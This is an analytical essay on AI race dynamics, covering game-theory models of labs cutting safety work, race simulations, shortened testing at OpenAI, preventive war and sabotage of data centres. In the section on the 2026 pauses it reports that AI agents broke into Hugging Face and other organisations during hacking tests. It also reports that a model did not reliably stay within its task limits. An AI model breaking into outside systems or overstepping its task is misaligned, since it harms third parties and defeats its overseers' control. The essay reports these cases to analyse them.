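Nobody can yet say how likely a tenfold acceleration of science is, and there are very few measurements of AI's effect on research. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by producing good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories longer. The prospect of a transparent ocean therefore justifies studying detection and protecting submarines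 better, but not assuming that submarines will soon be useless.

### What a lead in AI would still be worth

If Fearon is right, AI leadership would add to a country's wealth and conventional strength without cancelling a rival's deterrent. The United States could become several times richer than China and still be unable to invade it safely, just as the United States cannot safely invade North Korea despite being far richer.

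Conventional strength would still matter where nuclear threats are hard to believe. Fearon thinks AI could help a country seize or hold territory that its opponent cares about but would not risk its cities for. In his example, better targeting lets China disable American forces in the first days of an attack on Taiwan. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from ethnic Armenian forces. He guesses that AI will usually favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. That would help Taiwan more than China, although a defender who adopted the technology late could lose before catching up.

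Hendrycks and colleagues call a milder kind of supremacy "subnuclear dominance". A country might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly shut down another's power grid, banks and hospitals but leave its nuclear forces working. Fearon would answer that the victim could threaten nuclear retaliation if the damage were severe enough. That threat is believable if the victim's survival is at stake, but much less so over a trade dispute or a blackout of a few days. A strong lead in AI could therefore give a country more influence in ordinary disputes than a larger nuclear arsenal has done.

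This supports part of the claim that AI leadership matters more than nuclear leadership, because extra warheads add little once a country has a secure deterrent. Supporters of the claim usually give a different reason. Having a secure deterrent at all may still matter more than leading in AI, since it protects a country from conquest even when its economy and technology are weak. For a nuclear power that fears falling behind, keeping its weapons hidden and its communications secure is a more certain protection than trying to stay first in AI.

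## Why rivals in a race cut safety work

Trying to stay first in AI can also make the AI more dangerous. Testing a model and fixing its faults takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead, so a developer with a close rival has a reason to do less of it. Game theorists have found that this reason is usually strongest when the rivals are nearly level and each would hate to see the other win. The companies' conduct only partly fits this. OpenAI has shortened its safety testing and Anthropic has given up a promise to pause, but in 2026 both also stopped some of their work, mostly after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

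### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team decides how much safety work to do, and each unit of safety work reduces its progress by the same amount. The team that makes the most progress finishes first. Whether its AI causes a disaster depends only on that team's safety work, because no other team gets to deploy its own.

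| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, or skill at building AI | 0 to µ, all values equally likely |
| µ | The highest possible capability; the higher it is, the less a team gains by skimping on safety | Above 0 |
| s | A team's safety, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins | 0 to 1 |
| c − s | A team's score | The highest wins |
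| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success | 0 to 1 |

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, an enmity of 1, and full knowledge of each other. If the stronger team were perfectly safe, its score would be 0.5, and the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety below 0.6. The stronger team would then cut its safety to get back in front, and the cuts would continue until the weaker team had no safety left and scored 1.1. The stronger team could then keep a safety of just under 0.4 and still win, with about a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

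Halving the enmity makes the race much safer, lowering the risk of disaster to 20%. The weaker team now gets some benefit from its rival's success, so it stops cutting safety sooner, and the stronger team can keep a safety level of 0.8. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the weaker team. To win itself, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, so it would gain nothing by winning.

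Both results are Nash equilibria, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the rule is:

leader's safety = lead over the second team / enmity (but never more than 1)

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, the team with a capability of 1.5 would keep a safety level of 0.75, because it is probably ahead and does not know that a rival is close.

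If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en).

With capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

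| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' strengths also raises it. A team that knows only its own strength takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When all strengths are public, even a very strong team has to cut safety work if another is close behind.

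Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If capability ranges up to 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own strength, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Making every team's strength public can also be safer than keeping it private when enmity is low and capability matters little.

### What the model takes for granted

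The model assumes that safety work slows a team down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly assumes that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. This assumption is plausible for a month of extra testing, but some safety work also improves the product. A company can charge more for a model that reliably follows instructions, so it has a reason to do that work even in a race. The trade-off applies to precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

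Unlike real developers, the teams also agree on how dangerous their work is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Several of the developers dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to build a frontier model, so there are far fewer serious competitors.

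Finally, each team in the model chooses only once, the team with the highest score always wins, and the winner gets everything. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the results change.

### Luck, laggards and the chance to stop

Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly ahead may still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this with a number m, which they call decisiveness. For two rivals, their formula amounts to:

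chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, cutting safety hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so the state has little reason to cut it.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rival states to know each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The earlier warning about knowledge therefore applies mainly to races that a very small lead can decide.

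They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and secrecy and spending grew. That year the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained when the bomb was tested in 1945. The example supports the model only loosely, because the United States had also entered the war by then, which was reason enough to hurry.

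In reality, the loser of a race may also run dangerous tests. If its tests account for half of the danger, enmity is 1 and no side knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, each side does half as much safety work as it would if all the danger came from the winner. Each side's caution still reduces its chance of winning just as much, but can no longer remove the whole danger.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can wait until they understand a technology before using it. A state that is far behind usually waits, because it would probably lose even if it took risks. A bitter rival that is behind but still capable may gamble on a technology it does not understand. If it caught up, it would have less need to gamble, so the shared risk would fall. This contradicts the 2013 model, in which a narrower gap is more dangerous.

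Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and both sides consider it too dangerous to use. If researchers reduce the chance to 10% and one side then decides to use the system, the actual risk rises from zero to 10%. Small improvements are therefore worrying when they make a dangerous system look acceptable. If both sides would use the system anyway, making it safer helps.

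Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when two rival firms would stop developing a risky technology. If another year of work would raise a firm's profits by 10% and carry a 6% risk of a disaster that ends both businesses, the firm carries on. Once the risk is greater than the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by that point. If they find out too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

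Learning that a competitor is nearly as capable can lead a developer to cut safety work, but being able to see that the competitor has stopped makes it easier for the developer to stop too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of teams. Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts more of those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each can expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that held back alone would still be exposed to the others' mistakes.

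Competition is only one cause of haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates its effect from those of two other causes: firms prefer early profits to later ones, and they ignore harm to other people. A company without a rival could therefore still do too little testing.

### How people behave in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

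The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this evidence was weaker.

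This resembles the laggard who gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but the researchers found the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test it. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when an accident would harm everyone.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer game called Intelligence Rising. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its researchers between projects, some of which it can keep secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or steam power did. When a team deploys this AI, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe, and the odds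 depend on earlier safety work.

Three of the researchers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players in the role of companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the organiser explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team ever delayed because of immediate safety concerns, although many players already knew the risks. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

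This result is striking, but the game was designed so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The same people ran the games, judged the moves and wrote the study. They had filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence depends on their memories. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, but they were playing roles and didn't face the real consequences of a catastrophe. Time was also limited, so the session could end while a player was waiting to act.

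### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Reports from inside OpenAI give better evidence, though they depend on anonymous sources. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed new safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

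*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that two years later some had less than a week with a newer model, o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which is probably part of the explanation, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automated tests can't replace two months of people looking for problems that nobody has thought of yet.

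Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work to prepare for AGI, warned when he left in October 2024 that treating AI as a zero-sum contest between countries makes corner-cutting on safety and security more likely. He had written about the problem in 2019, while at OpenAI, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield. The paper argues that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons may be too weak for AI.

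Companies have also made their safety promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, but only after confirming that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

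Anthropic's policy is close to the rule in the 2013 model, where a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A reasonable defence of the policy is that the world is no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one finishes first. But if every company adopted it, only a clear leader would ever pause, so no company would pause when the best ones were close together.

Hegseth applied similar reasoning to the armed forces when he judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Whether he is right depends on how much speed the military gains by accepting flaws and how much that speed is worth. Suppose less testing raises the chance of winning a contest by 20 percentage points and the chance of a disaster by 5. If losing is a tenth as bad as a disaster, the better odds of winning offset only 2 points of disaster risk and the shortcut is a mistake, but if losing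 is half as bad, they offset 10 points and the shortcut is justified. Race framing makes losing look worse and the same shortcut look more sensible.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

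These pauses refute the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer with close rivals never slows down. But both companies paused after their systems had harmed outsiders. Anyone could trace the break-ins to them, and more break-ins would have brought investigations and driven away customers. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a disaster hurts all teams equally, including the one that causes it. Companies may be much quicker to stop work that endangers their own business than work whose risks fall on everyone. The two companies also paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

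A later decision by OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the model. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the system did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This time the company acted on a test result before the system reached the public, which no team did in 43 games of Intelligence Rising. However, it did so after a summer of break-ins, and it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had less to lose by waiting than if it had had nothing new to offer. Nobody knows whether it would have held back a system that put it far ahead.

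### Whether a large lead buys caution

Some supporters of racing use the same logic to argue for a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that with a healthy lead, the United States could spend part of it on safety. A developer that is a year ahead can test for six months and still finish first, which a two-week lead would not allow.

In the 2013 model, a larger lead allows more safety when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. OpenAI's testing times fit this pattern. It spent months testing GPT-4 when it had few close rivals, and much less time testing later models once others had caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the same conclusion if the rival is too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning, but not if the rival is hostile and still capable, since that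 rival may gamble. A hostile country might also attack before the leader finishes.

How careful an AI company can be depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, not on its country's lead. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.45, and a Chinese company has 0.9. The best American company is 0.6 ahead of the Chinese company but only 0.05 ahead of its American rival. With an enmity of 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.05. Export controls that reduced the Chinese company's capability to 0.5 would not change that level.

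The model also takes each team's capability as given. But a country has to build its lead, and if it rushes to do so, it takes risks now for the chance to be careful later. Chips, electricity and better security against theft can widen a lead without reducing testing. Even then, the lead improves safety only if the developer spends the extra time on safety work instead of getting further ahead.

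## How a race could lead to war

A country that builds a lead in AI has to keep it long enough to use it, and a rival that expects to lose might attack first. Two rivals could also fight because each believes it is stronger, or because automated weapons escalate a crisis before leaders understand it. For now, fear of nuclear retaliation and doubt about superintelligence make it unlikely that China or the United States would go to war just to stop the other's AI programme. The risk would rise sharply if one country's AI suddenly began to improve much faster and the other noticed.

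### Why a declining state might attack

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. War wastes lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may doubt that the other side will keep its word, since no world government can enforce a treaty. Fearon calls this inability to make a binding promise a commitment problem.

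Promises are hardest to believe when power is about to change hands. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of commitment problem, including the kind behind preventive war, have the same cause: a large and rapid shift in power. In his basic model, the winner of a war takes the whole prize, less whatever the fighting destroys. On that assumption, a simple condition for a preventive attack is:

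p₁ × (1 − d) × V > v + p₂ × (1 − d) × (V − v)

V is the total value of what the two states dispute, and v is the part they will enjoy before power shifts. War destroys a share d of the value. The declining state's chance of winning is p₁ before the shift and p₂ after it. The left side is what the declining state can expect from fighting now. The right side is the most it can expect from peace. That is everything until the shift, and afterward only as much as it could still win by fighting, because a stronger rival has no reason to leave it more.

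Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 30% of it. Each can expect 0.5 × 70 = 35 points from fighting now. In a year, the first state will gain a decisive advantage through AI, and the second's chance of winning a war will fall to 5%. If the second state waits, it can get at most 10 points this year and about 3 after that, so it attacks now. The first state would rather promise it 50 points than fight, but nobody could make the first state keep that promise once it was dominant.

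The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, it would end up just as weak after nine years, but waiting would be better than fighting in every one of those years. The damage from war matters too. If war destroyed 80% of the prize, fighting would bring 10 points and waiting almost 11, so even a state about to fall hopelessly behind would wait. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making it so destructive, unless a government thinks it can keep its attack small.

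The nuclear age provides some evidence of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

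### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) turns this reasoning against supporters of a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. The case for such a programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden gain, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and the gain must be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

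If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think it might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hacking, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They identify only three ways to race without a serious risk of war and reject all three.

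| Why rivals might not attack | Katzke and Futerman's objection |
|---|---|
| They have not realised what superintelligence could do | Then they are not racing to build it, so the United States does not need to race either |
| They do not know how close the United States is | Power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give away such a large project |
| They expect to win the race themselves | Then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety |

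If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer not to race if each trusts the other to hold back. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these figures, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

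That result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner might still face a war, lose control of its AI, or see the few people who control the system take over the country. A government that thought it could avoid these dangers might value winning alone at more than 10 points. It would then race regardless of what its rival did.

### If rivals doubt that superintelligence is near

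A state has much less reason to attack if it doubts that its rival will gain a decisive advantage. In the numerical example above, the declining state was certain that its rival would gain one within a year. If it thought there was only a 10% chance of this, and that the two would otherwise stay equal, it would do better to wait. It would attack only if it put the chance above about 23%. The exact threshold depends on invented figures, but some such threshold exists whenever war is destructive.

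*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would strike a rival's AI project. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would risk nuclear war over work that looks harmless. But the paper makes an exception for a rival whose AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

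China might also not want to stop American progress. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. In that case, destroying American laboratories would destroy research that China wanted to use.

Scepticism therefore weakens the Manhattan Trap, at least for now. Katzke and Futerman reply that if rivals don't believe in superintelligence, the United States has no need to race. That doesn't quite follow, because a government might want to finish before its rivals changed their minds. But it couldn't count on them staying sceptical. Officials who promise voters dominance through AI, and companies that build enormous data centres to achieve it, give rivals good reasons to start believing in superintelligence.

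*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could push states towards preventive war over AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper found that the risk depends on whether leaders believe AI will be very powerful. The newsletter points out that people who advise governments help leaders prepare by explaining how powerful AI might become, but may also give them a reason to attack.

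### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. The possible responses get steadily harsher:

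1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a model's training.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missile or bomb attacks on data centres and their power stations.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because sabotaging a data centre is much easier than protecting one. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to make clear what would provoke it and how it would respond. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to allow inspections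 so that nobody attacks a site that only runs ordinary services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to delay superintelligence while states find safer arrangements.

The plan requires a state to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that spies could ever learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Much progress also comes from better methods, which a few researchers can develop without a new building.

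Timing an attack is just as difficult because, according to the same essay, there is no obvious point at which to launch one. If a state attacks early, it starts a conflict over what may be an ordinary product, but if it waits for proof, the dangerous system may already exist and its owner may have copied it to other sites.

Even a well-timed attack might fail or escalate. According to the essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Destroying a few data centres might delay a project by only a few months. A much larger attack would look like the start of a general war, and the victim would have little time to decide whether it was one.

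Covert sabotage is less likely to escalate, but it is a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training a large model is unpredictable, so the victim might mistake sabotage for bad luck. A government that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to give up its project. To make the threat credible, the saboteur would have to reveal some of what it can do, and the other side could then fix the weaknesses that the sabotage relies on.

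Mueller adds that a country cannot deter a desperate rival by threatening to damage the rival's AI in return. A state that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to cripple the leader's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader must therefore threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely if the threat fails.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disable, so that a rival would gain less from an attack and have less reason to try one. But Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, because they fear that a well-protected project would look like a bid for dominance. A country cannot follow both recommendations, though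 it can protect itself against thieves and minor sabotage without making its data centres able to withstand missiles.

### When both sides expect to win

States can also fight because at least one of them is wrong about who is stronger. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of a prize worth 100 points, each expects 56 points from fighting, and no division of the prize can give them both that much.

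Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians saw no need to make real concessions to a country they thought too weak to attack. They would not have believed Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan could not explain its war plan without ruining it, so it attacked and won the war.

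AI makes this kind of mistake easier because it is much harder to measure than an arsenal, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes. A state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. It would also find its own strength as hard to prove as Japan did, because demonstrating how it could disable an enemy's radar would show the enemy what to fix.

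Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what AI can do. Even if AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a leader who thinks a rival's AI is about to do so may attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors.

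He is still fairly optimistic. States are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and their leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If so, power would shift slowly enough for governments to adjust. But leaders who expected a sudden jump, even wrongly, would not think they had time to adjust.

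### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, draws the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no country knows how far the others have got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten the dangerous period, and that AGI could then help prevent wars by showing leaders how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions.

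She uses "openness" to mean that governments and companies would reveal enough information, such as test results and how much computing power they use, for others to follow their progress. They would not have to publish their models. This openness would make a mistake like Russia's in 1904 less likely.

But openness would not remove the commitment problem. In the numerical example, both states know everything about each other and one still attacks. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If a government could see exactly how close its rival was to a decisive advantage, it would also know when to strike.

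Speed makes this worse because the same shift in power would happen in less time. It also gives each side a reason to hide its progress, and Kreps accepts that a country that opens up could lose out to one that doesn't. Governments could adopt the openness she recommends without speeding up. Her case for speed also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so that going faster would shorten a long period of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, going faster would save little time.

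### Crises that move too fast

In May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices, which largely recovered within about half an hour. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same collection, warns of a "flash war" that starts in a similar way. One side's automated system reacts to something it classifies as an attack, the other side's system responds, and both do serious damage before anyone can intervene.

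Fast weapons can also make a deliberate first strike more attractive. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunmen who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who can each shoot the other in the back. Peace breaks down if:

chance of winning by striking first − chance of winning after the other strikes first > the two sides' combined costs of war

Suppose a state would have an 80% chance of winning a war if it struck first and a 30% chance if its enemy did. Striking first then raises its chance of winning by 50 points. If each side would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, their combined loss is only 40 points, so under any settlement at least one side will be tempted to attack. AI could increase the advantage of striking first if it made an opening cyberattack more effective. But war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a large advantage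 from striking first would seldom outweigh the losses.

A government that feared such an attack might let machines decide when to fire back. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. An enemy could trick an automated launch system, or officers under pressure could trust it too much. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover conventional weapons or hacking, and a flash war could begin with either.

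Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to start wars by itself in the near future, and he finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But in past crises people decided whether to fire, and they often had days to think. Kennedy took almost a week to choose a naval blockade after he learned of the missiles in Cuba. If AI shortened that time to minutes, the historical evidence would be a much weaker guide to whether a war could start by accident.

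### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would worsen tensions and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China's claim is much older than the chip industry, so AI would be an additional motive.

If China feared losing the race, it might see a blockade of Taiwan as less dangerous than an attack on American soil. A blockade would cut off the supply of new chips to American companies, but the chips they had already installed would keep working. It would do little to stop a project that was months from success, though it could badly slow a race that was going to last for years. It would also hurt Chinese companies that rely on Taiwanese chips, but American export controls reduce that loss because they already keep many of the best chips out of China.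 The more American AI companies depend on Taiwan, the more reason the United States has to defend it.

Mueller notes that even if a war over Taiwan started for other reasons, either side might also attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give in. Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

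## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what the word does

The United States and China compete in AI, but their competition does not yet meet the usual scholarly definition of an arms race. American spending plans for 2027 come much closer to it than those of a few years ago. There is little public evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence before Washington does. The companies trying hardest to build it first are American, and they are mostly racing each other. But governments have raced against rivals who were far behind or had largely given up, and their fears sometimes helped create a real contest.

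### The arms-race test

"There is no AI arms race," Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a 1979 definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under this definition, two roughly comparable states whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other must both raise military spending abnormally fast, and must do so because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace found that military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race, and sometimes by as much as 25%.

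Scharre accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable enough and closely tied enough to qualify as racing, but they did not meet the test on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of the total. Private companies spent far more, but mostly on things other than weapons.

The Pentagon's request for 2027 would raise its budget by more than 40% in a year, and the request for its drone office is over two hundred times the previous amount. If Congress doesn't pass the separate law the plan depends on, the budget would grow by about 10% before inflation, close to Wallace's line. China's published defence budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2022, which is faster than normal but below the line. China probably spends more than it publishes, though outsiders can't tell whether the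 hidden part is growing faster. On these numbers, the United States may be about to start an arms build-up that China has not clearly joined. Much of the American money would go to ships, missiles and missile defence.

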